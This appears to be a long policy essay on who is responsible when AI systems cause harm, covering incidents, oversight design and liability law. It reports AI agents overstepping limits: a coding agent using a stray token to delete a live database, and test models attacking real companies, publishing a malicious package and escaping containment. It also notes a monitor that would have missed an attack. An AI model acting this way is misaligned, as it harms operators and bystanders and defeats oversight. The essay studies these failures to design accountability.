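In late April, a coding agent made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent ran into a problem with its credentials and decided to fix it. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The deletion took about nine seconds and also erased the backups.

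Three months later, on July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during tests of their hacking skills. The company Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

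| | PocketOS | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Who gave the access** | PocketOS had a token that could delete live data in a file the agent could read | Irregular's environment had an open internet connection, and Anthropic ran the models without their usual cybersecurity safeguards |
| **Who could have stopped the act** | PocketOS, by restricting the token. Its cloud provider, by requiring a second confirmation. Cursor, by making the agent ask first | Anthropic or Irregular, by checking the connection or watching the logs. Anthropic, by telling the models which systems were off limits |
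| **Public explanations** | Most headlines called the agent "rogue", and the agent wrote a confession | Anthropic first called the incidents mainly an operational failure, then also found fault with the models |

The PocketOS agent broke explicit safety rules the company had given it, but it could not have deleted anything without the token. Brinsa's account, which comes from a consultant's blog, does not settle how much each company was at fault. It does show how little the word "rogue" explains. The agent's confession, which listed the rules it had broken, may help engineers understand what happened, but it does not explain why a token with that power was in the file or why the provider did not ask for confirmation.

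### Two explanations for the break-ins

Anthropic's case is more complicated because the company's explanation changed. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and obtained several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public repository for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

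In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software and setup around a model, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic said the models had believed that the real systems were part of the exercise. It said that both it and Irregular had made mistakes, but that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". By August 31, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment.

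In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident, with clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had recklessly pursued their task. Some of Anthropic's newer monitoring software would also have missed the PyPI attack, because it would have classified everything as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

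Both explanations can be true. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed, and an open connection would have done no harm if the models had left real systems alone. Blaming the models still leaves Anthropic responsible, because it trained them. Blaming the model would be more convenient for a business that had licensed Claude and given it too much access, because the business could hold Anthropic responsible for the model's behavior. Anthropic could in turn blame the business for the access.

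Anthropic was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution, although the September assessment was harsher on its models than the July one. Anthropic has also given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

### What nobody could have foreseen

Companies are sometimes right that they could not have predicted what an AI did, and when they are, courts should take that into account. American negligence law generally requires a duty, a breach of it, damage, and a sufficient connection between the breach and the damage. Nguyen and colleagues taught their mock jurors to judge that connection by whether the harm was foreseeable. If courts ignored foreseeability when deciding fault, they would treat a developer that had tested its system for a year the same as one that had never tested it. They might also blame the maker of a general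 language model for a refusal by an insurer it had never heard of.

Anthropic could make part of this argument. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its limits, and its checks before release had not shown that such serious misbehavior was possible. But it had already reported milder forms of the same behavior. It could also have foreseen that a model told to break into computers might, if connected to the internet, break into the wrong ones, even without predicting a malicious package on PyPI.

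The argument therefore depends on how precisely a company must foresee the harm, as it did in the philosophers' disagreement about the manager who became a jerk. Schneier cites tests that found mistakes in about 10 percent of Google's AI summaries. Google could not have known that its system would accuse these particular publishers of fraud, but it could expect some of the mistakes to damage somebody's reputation. PocketOS may not have imagined that an agent would search an unrelated file for a token, but it could more easily have foreseen that an agent might misuse a powerful token it can read.

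More harms also become foreseeable as companies learn from one another's accidents. Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident where the model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved in similar ways about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic warns that the simulation may not predict real-world behavior, but a company that now gives such a model an open connection can hardly claim that an attack was unforeseeable. Frankfurt Kurnit similarly cautions that care that seems reasonable today may look like negligence once the industry settles on standards.

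Some obligations remain when nobody could have foreseen a harm. The insurer would still have to honor the patient's policy even if nobody at either company deserved blame.

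## Design requirements for records, review and instructions

Even if the insurer honored the policy in full, the stroke patient would not regain the use of her hand. It would be better to stop such refusals before they are sent, or at least to know afterwards who allowed them. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) argues that a company's liability has to take effect before the AI acts, through preventive controls and evidence that others can review. The threat of a penalty can make a company more careful, but it does not deter the software that chooses the action.

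Each way of producing deniability suggests a requirement that would make that harder. But an organization can meet each requirement on paper while defeating the requirement's purpose, so an outside auditor needs a way to test whether it works in practice.

| Mechanism | Requirement | Auditor's test | How to defeat it on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and knowledge belong to different people | One role has both authority and capacity for each irreversible decision | Give the person a past case on the usual screen and see whether she can reach the right decision and carry it out | Appoint someone senior who never opens a file |
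| Reviewers get more cases than they can check | A cap on cases per reviewer | Divide working minutes by logged cases and compare the result with the time a proper check takes | Declare that a proper check takes one minute |
| An approval looks the same whether or not anyone checked | Seeded errors and published override rates | Plant known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch | Plant obvious mistakes, or warn the reviewers |
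| There are too many cases to check one by one | An owner for the whole batch or system | Ask the owner for the error rate and for proof that they can stop the system | Name an owner who has no power to stop anything |
| A goal leaves the method unsaid | A written goal with permitted and forbidden methods | Trace the results to the methods that produced them | Forbid every wrongful method, then set a target that no other method can reach |
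| Nobody can show who caused what | Tamper-evident logs that tie each action to whoever delegated it, with fixed retention | Follow random refusals back to a person | Log every click but not what the screen showed |
| People avoid confirming what they suspect | Specified tests, and a signed record of any decision not to run one | Compare the schedule with the results and repeat a sample | Test only easy claims |

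### Meaningful human control

Many of these requirements put into practice an idea called *meaningful human control*, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions:

- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
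- **Tracing.** At least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

A person who presses a button before each decision does not meet either condition just by pressing it.

An auditor can check tracking by changing one fact at a time. Suppose the system refuses 200 claims that lack a hospital letter, and the policy would cover each of them with the letter. The auditor adds the letters and runs the claims again. If only 30 are then paid, the system responds to the letter in 15 percent of these cases. The auditor should also change facts that ought to make no difference, such as how close the department is to its savings target.

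The insurer's system does track the manager's reasons. If he raised his target from 8 to 10 percent and the engineer adjusted the cutoff, refusals would rise as he wished. The check is therefore useful only if someone has written down beforehand which reasons the system should track. For an insurer, these should be the terms of the policy and the patient's medical needs.

To check tracing, the auditor asks who answers for the system, then interviews that person about which claims the system gets wrong, how often, and what they would do if the rate doubled. The insurer's engineer could answer the questions about errors but doesn't consider refusals her responsibility, while the clinician accepts that approving refusals is her job but couldn't answer the questions. Neither meets the tracing requirement on her own.

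Mao and colleagues propose a more systematic way to find such mismatches. Analysts list what the system does and what role each person has, look for gaps between the two, and write an oversight requirement for each gap. In a user study, experts rated the resulting documents higher on average than those from a standard method on six of seven quality measures. But most participants were students, nobody has validated the method in a real industrial project, and the study does not show that the method reduces harm.

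### Review that can catch mistakes

Careful review takes a lot of staff time, so an organization should save it for decisions whose effects it cannot undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would put stricter limits on deleting a database than on drafting an email. A decision can have permanent effects even if the organization can change it later. If an insurer reverses its refusal to cover a test the patient has already had, it can pay the bill late with interest. But a stroke patient who is refused treatment may lose her chance to recover while she waits for an appeal.

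Suppose 320 of 400 daily refusals concern past bills and 80 concern care that patients are waiting for. At 12 minutes per case, two clinicians could check all 80 in a day. The other 320 would need an owner who checks a random sample, knows the error rate and can stop the whole batch. The owner should also be able to send a case for individual review, since a refused bill can bankrupt a patient.

Romanchuk and Bondar also describe the option of letting the system decide on its own authority and holding the organization liable for the results. They concede that no person would then be responsible for individual decisions. This would at least end the pretense that a clinician had made those decisions.

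A cap of 40 cases a day depends on the estimate of 12 minutes per case, and an insurer has an incentive to choose a lower estimate. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests that any organization ask who would review the additional decisions, and who could stop the system, if it used its AI system a hundred times as much. An insurer that would leave the additional reviews to the same two clinicians does not really have a cap.

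*Seeded errors* are a better way to find out how much time reviewers need. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice. An insurer could take old claims that it now knows to be valid, mix them in with the day's refusals, and count how many the clinicians overturn. Software would have to intercept these test cases before any letter went to a patient. The insurer should also include some correct refusals, because otherwise a clinician who objected to everything would get a perfect score.

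An organization can use the results to estimate how many real errors get through. If clinicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their detection rate is 60 percent. If they also caught 90 real errors that month, there were probably about 150 in total (90 ÷ 0.6), so about 60 patients received wrong refusals. The estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

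Small audits are better at exposing bad review than at confirming good review. If a clinician misses all of 20 planted errors, we can be 95 percent confident that she catches fewer than 14 percent of such errors. If she catches 18 of the 20, her true rate could still be as low as 68 percent.

To set the cap, the insurer could give clinicians 2, 6, 12 or 20 minutes per case and see when extra time stops helping them find errors. If they still miss the same errors after 20 minutes, the problem is probably the information they can see. For example, if the summary left out the hospital's letter, every clinician would miss the error, which would help clear the one who approved the stroke patient's refusal. But if the insurer used the scores to discipline clinicians without checking whether anyone could have caught the errors, it would worsen the moral crumple zone.

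Seeded errors also make it possible to interpret override rates, meaning how often reviewers reject the system's recommendation.

| | Reviewers catch most planted errors | Reviewers miss most planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Few overrides** | The system probably makes few mistakes | Reviewers are probably approving without checking |
| **Many overrides** | The system makes many mistakes, and reviewers find them | Reviewers are rejecting recommendations for some other reason |

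An insurer that published only its override rate could improve the figure by telling clinicians to overturn a few cheap refusals each week.

Tomašev and colleagues would also make approval harder in uncertain or critical cases, for instance by requiring a written reason. They warn that reviewers who receive too many such requests will stop thinking about them. An insurer should at least require as much effort to approve a refusal as to reject one. Otherwise its clinicians would be in the position of the recruiting director who had to explain only her disagreements with the AI.

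The studies of loan officers and child welfare workers described earlier show that human review can improve decisions, but they did not test caps, seeded errors or published override rates. Airport security shows that seeded errors are practical in a job with many repetitive cases, though not that they would reduce wrong refusals.

### Instructions that include the method

The manager asked only for 8 percent less spending. Under the requirement for instructions, he would have to write something like "Save 8 percent by negotiating lower prices and finding duplicate bills. Do not refuse treatment that the policy covers. Ask before using any other method."

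The record should also include an estimate of what the permitted methods can achieve, and the name of whoever made it. If lower prices and duplicate bills could save only 3 percent, the other 5 percent of an 8 percent target would have to come from somewhere else, whatever the instruction forbids. Afterwards, the department should account for its savings. Suppose it cut $8 million from spending of $100 million, with $3 million coming from the permitted methods and $5 million from additional refusals. The manager could no longer say he had no idea how the system met his target. This comparison would also help if he had written an innocent instruction but given a different one in conversation.

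DeBardeleben describes an AI agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could get the simulation to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance, or by dropping a diagnostic that would have revealed a physical error. Either method would satisfy an instruction to finish the job. Nobody can list every bad method in advance, so a list of permitted methods, with a duty to ask about anything else, is safer than a list of prohibitions. This approach is slower, because the agent will sometimes stop to ask about something harmless.

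Written prohibitions are not enough by themselves. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, general appeals to honesty often failed where a specific prohibition worked, but the PocketOS agent broke even explicit rules. Where possible, the organization should remove the agent's ability to use a forbidden method. For example, the insurer could prevent the system from recommending refusal while any page in the file remains unread. An auditor could then test this by submitting a claim with an unreadable page and checking whether the system can still recommend refusal.

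### Logs that nobody can quietly alter

Fujitsu's staff could change subpostmasters' accounts without their knowledge. A *tamper-evident log* makes such changes visible:

1. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from the contents of each entry. Changing even one character produces a different hash.
2. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone later alters entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501.
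3. Someone determined could recalculate every later entry, so the organization regularly gives the latest hash to an outsider, such as a regulator. A rewritten log will not match the outsider's copy.

Tamper-evidence protects a log from changes but does not make its entries true. Romanchuk and Bondar give the example of software that treats the words "tests: pass" in an agent's report as proof that the tests ran. A tamper-evident log would preserve that unverified claim. Entries should therefore distinguish what a system reported from what somebody confirmed. A log can also omit events, so auditors should start from the letters that patients received and check that each has a matching entry.

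*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logging inputs, outputs and timestamps is not enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes also recording when authority passes from one party to another, when oversight takes place and who owns the final decision. The paper illustrates this proposal with an invented hiring process and the Air Canada case rather than testing it in an organization. The insurer's log should also show what was on the clinician's screen and for how long.

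A complete list of an agent's actions can leave out the decisions that mattered most. In July 2026, as DeBardeleben recounts, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test of its hacking skills and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over several days. No person directed each step, but OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced exploits, reduced its tendency to refuse such work, and relied on containment that failed. A delegation log should name the people who made choices like these.

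Organizations should have to keep logs for at least as long as a victim can sue. In England, this is generally six years for a breach of contract. Keeping logs that long creates a privacy risk, since they would contain patients' medical details and a minute-by-minute record of clinicians' work. Strictly limiting who can read them would address this better than deleting them early.

### A duty to test

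The manager could avoid finding out by canceling a test or never answering the engineer's email. A duty to test would require the insurer to compare a random sample of refusals with the full files every quarter, and to report how many refusals it reverses on appeal. Anyone who decided against a test would have to sign a statement explaining why.

The duty needs a deadline. If there is no final report by then, the person in charge should count as having decided against the test. Ignoring an email would then have the same effect as canceling the test, and nobody would need to prove that the person deliberately stayed ignorant. The same rule would have made it harder for the Australian officials to leave unwelcome legal advice in draft.

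Somebody other than the insurer should specify the tests, because an insurer that chose its own could pick a small sample or exclude claims with handwritten letters. If 5 percent of refusals are wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 36 percent chance of containing no wrong refusals (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36), while a sample of 100 has less than a 1 percent chance. The insurer could also send the results only to its lawyers, so the duty should include reporting them to the regulator.

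Competition is another reason to make the duty compulsory. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may skip expensive checks to undercut their rivals, and propose mandatory checks for tasks such as handling health data. Insurers may also skip checks to undercut their rivals.

### Chains of AI agents

An agent may pass part of its task to another agent, which may pass part of that to a third. Suppose the insurer's claims agent uses a second agent to summarize a file, and that agent uses a third to read the scanned pages. The insurer may have no contract with the company behind the third agent and no way to monitor it.

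Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent check the work of the agent it delegates to and send a signed report back up the chain. The claims agent would check the summary and confirm that the second agent had verified the page reader's work. An agent could not excuse a failure by blaming the agent it delegated to. Each agent would also pass on only the permissions the subtask needs, so the page reader could open this patient's file but could not change it or open anyone else's.

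A signed report can still be inaccurate, because the signature proves only who made it. In one of their examples, the report gives a quality score of 0.87. The insurer could not tell from that score that a letter was missing, but "read 31 of 34 pages" would show that some pages had not been read. They suggest that an independent body certify how each agent monitors others, which would help only if the certifier checked for problems like this one.

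They also propose *liability firebreaks*, points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. If the page reader's supplier disclaimed responsibility for handwriting, the second agent could not continue without doing one or the other. The manager might then have to decide whether to use software that skips handwritten letters, and there would be a record of his answer. But if agents asked him fifty such questions a day, he would probably approve them all without reading them.

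A dishonest principal could still divide a wrongful task into parts that each look harmless. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the harm may become clear only when someone puts the results together. Every record therefore needs a link to the original goal as well as to the previous agent. Their paper proposes a design without testing it, so it is unknown how well these chains of reports would work.

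### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act comes closest to making such requirements law, but its rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that most of the technical standards for these rules are still unfinished.

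Three articles matter most here:

- **Records.** Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, must the logs name the people who verified a result.
- **Design for oversight.** Under Article 14, the developer must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. For biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm each match before anyone acts on it.
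- **Use.** Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

Article 26 covers authority and capacity, and a regulator could reasonably read "support" to include enough time. But none of the three articles limits how many cases a reviewer handles or requires anyone to measure whether review catches mistakes. Being aware of automation bias would not help a clinician who has 1.2 minutes per case. Six months is also a short time to keep logs, since a patient may still be appealing when the insurer deletes them.

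Article 26 also leaves deployers some incentive to avoid learning about problems. A deployer must suspend a system when it has "reason to consider" that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But the deployer monitors the system on the basis of the developer's instructions, so if those don't mention wrong refusals, it might never look for them.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, warns that companies already treat an organizational chart as proof of oversight. It says real evidence would name the reviewer, state that person's authority to decide, list the events that trigger intervention and record what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

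These rules might not apply to the insurer. According to William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services*, draft guidelines from the European Commission put systems used solely for claims management outside the high-risk insurance category, which covers risk assessment and pricing. A system that decides eligibility for public health benefits on a government's behalf falls under a separate category. A private insurer could therefore face stricter rules when it sets a patient's premium than when it refuses to cover her treatment.

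Singapore's framework is written for AI agents, but following it is voluntary. The government published it in January 2026 and updated it on May 20 to address multi-agent systems, third-party agents and automation bias (Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Its measures include limits on agents' access to tools and data, and checkpoints where a human must approve (MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It advises that a human user or department should authorize what an agent does (CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*). It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). A good way to carry out those audits would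 be to plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

| | EU AI Act | Singapore's framework | Tomašev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Law, with high-risk rules from December 2027 | Voluntary guidance | Research proposal |
| **Review** | Competent overseers who can override and stop the system | Human approval at checkpoints, with audits of oversight | More effort for uncertain or critical decisions |
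| **Instructions** | Deployers follow the developer's instructions | Limits on autonomy, tools and data | Roles and limits agreed in advance, with narrower permissions at each step |
| **Records** | Automatic logs for at least six months | A person or department behind each agent | Signed reports and a permanent record of who delegated what |

### Which excuses survive at the insurer

If the insurer had met all the requirements before the stroke patient's claim arrived, the clinician would have had the full file and 12 minutes to read it, so she would probably have found the letter. If the insurer had still refused the claim, the records would have affected each person's excuse differently.

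| Excuse | What the records would contain | Whether it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician: "I couldn't see the letter" | What her screen showed and how long she had | Yes, if the letter was missing or unreadable |
| Manager: "I never asked for wrong refusals" | The permitted methods, what they could save, and where the savings came from | Only if the permitted methods could have met the target |
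| Manager: "I didn't know" | Test results, or his signed decision not to test | Only for errors that the tests could not have found |
| Engineer: "Claim decisions weren't my job" | Her warning about the cutoff, and who accepted it | Mostly, if she reported the error rate honestly |
| Insurer: "The system did it" | Who chose the cutoff and gave the system its powers | No |
| Everyone: "Nobody could have foreseen this" | Past test results and the date of the first complaint | Yes, until a test or complaint reveals the problem |

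The engineer keeps most of her excuse, but it no longer helps create a gap in responsibility, because the record names the person who accepted her warning. The clinician has a similar excuse if her screen left out the letter, but whoever approved the screen then has to explain why it did.

Some harm would still occur without anyone being to blame. In the version of the case where everyone was careful, a scanner had garbled the hospital's letter. The rule against refusing claims with unread pages would probably have caught that error, but it would not help if the hospital had never sent the letter.

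The requirements also would not stop an insurer from openly accepting a high error rate. Its medical director could sign a statement that 5 percent of refusals may be wrong, publish the figure and change nothing. Patients and regulators could at least dispute the figure, which they cannot do when nobody has measured the error rate. But a director who faced no consequences for signing would have little reason to lower the rate.

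## Named owners and liability that cannot be passed down

British financial regulators can fine such a director personally. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now also covers insurers, each firm settles in advance which executive answers for each part of its business. The regime works in three steps:

1. The firm checks that a candidate for a senior role is fit for it, and normally needs a regulator's approval before appointing her.
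2. A written statement sets out her responsibilities. Larger firms also draw up a map of everyone's responsibilities, so that a regulator can see whether anything is missing.
3. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can punish her if she didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The regulator has to prove that she failed to take reasonable steps, not that she knew about the breach. If she never asked for the error rate, her ignorance may itself show that failure. Parliament planned to make managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but dropped the idea before it took effect.

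The closest precedent for AI bought from a developer is probably the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank supervised its main supplier properly.

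Evidence about the regime's wider effect is thin. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run it, about 95 percent of survey respondents said the regime had improved individual behavior. But the respondents were regulated firms answering their regulator, and the evaluation did not compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

The UK government now wants to halve the burden on firms. It plans to let them appoint some senior managers without prior approval, and to move the rules on statements of responsibilities from legislation to the regulators' rulebooks. Its *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) reports that some respondents to the consultation warned that cutting too many senior roles could create accountability gaps or overload the remaining senior managers. Several also said that the annual certificates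 firms issue to less senior staff had become a formality, which is a risk for any rule that requires a signature.

### What a senior manager must do about AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other regulator, has decided against special rules for AI and relies largely on this regime. According to FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, the FCA's executive director David Geale told a parliamentary committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. Firms still have to decide which individual. If the insurer were British, its claims system could belong to the head of claims, the chief operating officer or the chief risk officer, and each could blame the others unless the map assigned the system to one of them.

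It is also unclear what counts as reasonable steps. The law firm HCR Law asks whether it is enough for a senior manager to understand the general idea of an AI tool. FD Capital adds that a model may change every week and contain parts the firm does not control. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how much assurance it expects from senior managers. More than 75 percent of British financial firms were already using AI, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*.

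On October 19 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in areas including governance and accountability (LawFuel, *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI*, 2026). A month later Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Firms may learn more from the first punishments. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to act on failings it has detected at more than 200 companies.

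According to the software company Aveni, the FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 found that the regime works while people operate an AI system or collaborate with it, but comes under pressure once they only approve or observe what the system does. Meaningful human control is then hard to demonstrate. The insurer's clinician, with 1.2 minutes for each case, is an approver of this kind. The standard is still possible to meet, because an executive who cannot show that anyone controls the system can choose not to use it for those decisions.

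### When the owner is the next scapegoat

In September 2026 *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether "responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) reports that of the 29 who responded, 72 percent agreed, 17 percent disagreed and 10 percent were neutral. Simon Chesterman, of the National University of Singapore, argued that talking as if agents "decide" makes it easier for firms and governments to launder responsibility. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management objected to treating agents as autonomous in high-stakes decisions, but thought it might be fine elsewhere. The poll collected opinions, so it doesn't show which kind of governance works.

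The article about the panel recommends that organizations "name a human accountable for every decision" and "govern the system, not the agent," so that the developer, the deployer and the people who chose the system's uses share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations are in tension, and that naming a person is much easier than setting up a system of shared responsibility.

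If the insurer named a person for each refusal, it would probably name the clinician who already signs 400 a day, which would formally make her a moral crumple zone. It would do better to name one executive for the whole system, who has to explain its refusals to patients and regulators. That executive would be accountable but not necessarily culpable, and the insurer would still owe the compensation. On that reading, the two recommendations are compatible.

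The role is fair only if she can do something about the refusals. At a minimum she needs:

- the power to stop the system or change its cutoff without permission from the manager whose target depends on it
- access to the full files, the complaints and the developer's test results, which the contract with the developer has to guarantee
- a direct line to the board, and a right to have her objections recorded
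- a budget of her own for testing
- few enough systems to understand each of them

The budget does not need to be large. Comparing 500 refusals with the full files takes 100 hours at 12 minutes each, which costs $10,000 at $100 an hour. The manager's target was worth $8 million. If she asks for the money and the chief executive says no, the record should name the chief executive as the owner of whatever the test would have found.

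The last item is harder to put a number on. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers one manager can supervise effectively, and ask how many AI agents a person can oversee without tiring or missing too many errors. Research on human organizations suggests that the answer depends on the task. An executive can probably learn the error rate of one claims system, but if she is the named owner of sixty agents in ten departments, she can't keep track of them all and is there mainly to take the blame.

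### Taking the savings away

An insurer can still profit from wrongful refusals even if it has a named owner for its system. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims worth $20,000 each, which saves $20 million. If patients could recover only by proving that somebody knew, and ten succeeded, the insurer would pay $200,000. Strict liability removes the need for that proof, so the directors' ignorance is no excuse, as with Britain's failure-to-prevent offenses. But many patients never seek compensation. If 200 do, the insurer pays $4 million and keeps $16 million.

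The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have proposed setting damages at the harm divided by the chance that the injurer has to pay for it. Here the chance is one in five, so each successful patient would receive $100,000, and the insurer would pay $20 million in total. A court or regulator could instead order the insurer to find the other 800 patients and pay them what it owes. This would remove the same savings, and the money would go to the patients who lost it.

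An organization can also try to pass its duty to a contractor. The law calls a duty *non-delegable* if the organization can hire someone else to do the work but remains liable when that person does it carelessly. In 2000 a ten-year-old English girl, Annie Woodland, suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson run by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held in 2013 that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty, so it would be liable for the contractor's negligence even if it had not been negligent itself. Courts in Arizona have held that an insurer can hire others to handle claims but remains responsible for handling them in good faith.

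These rules were made for human contractors. Liability in the Woodland case still depended on someone at the pool having been careless, and software cannot be careless in the legal sense. If the developer had tested its system properly, the insurer could argue that nobody had breached the duty. Legislators could close this gap by holding a system's decisions to the standard expected of a competent clinician.

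*Joint and several liability* addresses cases where one of several wrongdoers cannot pay. Suppose the stroke patient's loss is $100,000 and the developer is bankrupt. A court finds the developer 60 percent at fault, the insurer 30 percent, and the patient 10 percent because she missed a deadline to appeal.

| Rule | The insurer pays | The patient loses |
|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability: each defendant owes only its own share | $30,000 | $70,000 |
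| Joint and several liability: either defendant can owe the full $90,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51 percent at fault | $30,000 | $70,000 |

Under the second rule, the insurer can ask the developer for the other $60,000, though it will get little from a bankrupt company. It therefore has a reason to choose a supplier with enough money or good insurance. Under proportionate liability, a supplier with no money is almost an advantage to the insurer, which can blame the supplier and leave the patient without that share of the money. California's AB 316, which bars companies from blaming an AI's autonomy, would not stop the insurer from blaming the supplier.

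The rule can be harsh on a defendant who did little wrong. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a rich company that is 1 percent at fault can owe $99,000 of a $100,000 loss. They suggest a limited exception to proportionate liability, which would make those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would protect a victim when blame shifts from the company to a user who cannot pay, but not when it shifts to the victim herself, because her own share is deducted from the damages before anyone pays.

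### Europe's product liability law

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover full compensation from any of them, and no contract can limit what they owe the victim.

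The directive also deals with missing evidence. Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant does not disclose the evidence
- the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- or the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use.

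If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

This partly reverses the advantage of secrecy, since a developer that hides its test results may lose the case because of it. But the duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal. If the insurer owns the claims data, as Workday's customers own theirs, the developer may have nothing to disclose. A developer that never built a logging function is in a similar position, unless another law required one. According to the directive's preamble, the lack of a legally required logging function can support the second presumption. But the AI Act's logging rules do not apply yet and may never cover claims management.

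The directive would give the stroke patient a claim against the developer if she could show that the refusal caused her to lose the use of her hand. It would not normally give her a claim against the insurer, because the insurer did not make the system. It covers death, injury, and damage to property and personal data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so a patient who only had to pay her own bill would need another law. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have eased the burden of proof in claims based on fault, including claims against deployers, but the European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

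Patients in a country that misses the deadline may not be able to use the new rules. A directive generally binds private companies only through national legislation, so these patients could not rely on it directly against the developer. Their courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they could.

### Employees who report what they see

Courts and regulators usually learn of a harmful instruction only if somebody tells them. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues tested whether bystanders would report one at their own expense in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (2026). In a version of the die-roll game, 600 principals told either a person or an AI how strongly to favor profit over accuracy when reporting rolls, and false reports could cost a charity money. Another 300 people then saw principals' instructions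 and could pay to flag one, which canceled the principal's gain and gave the money to the charity.

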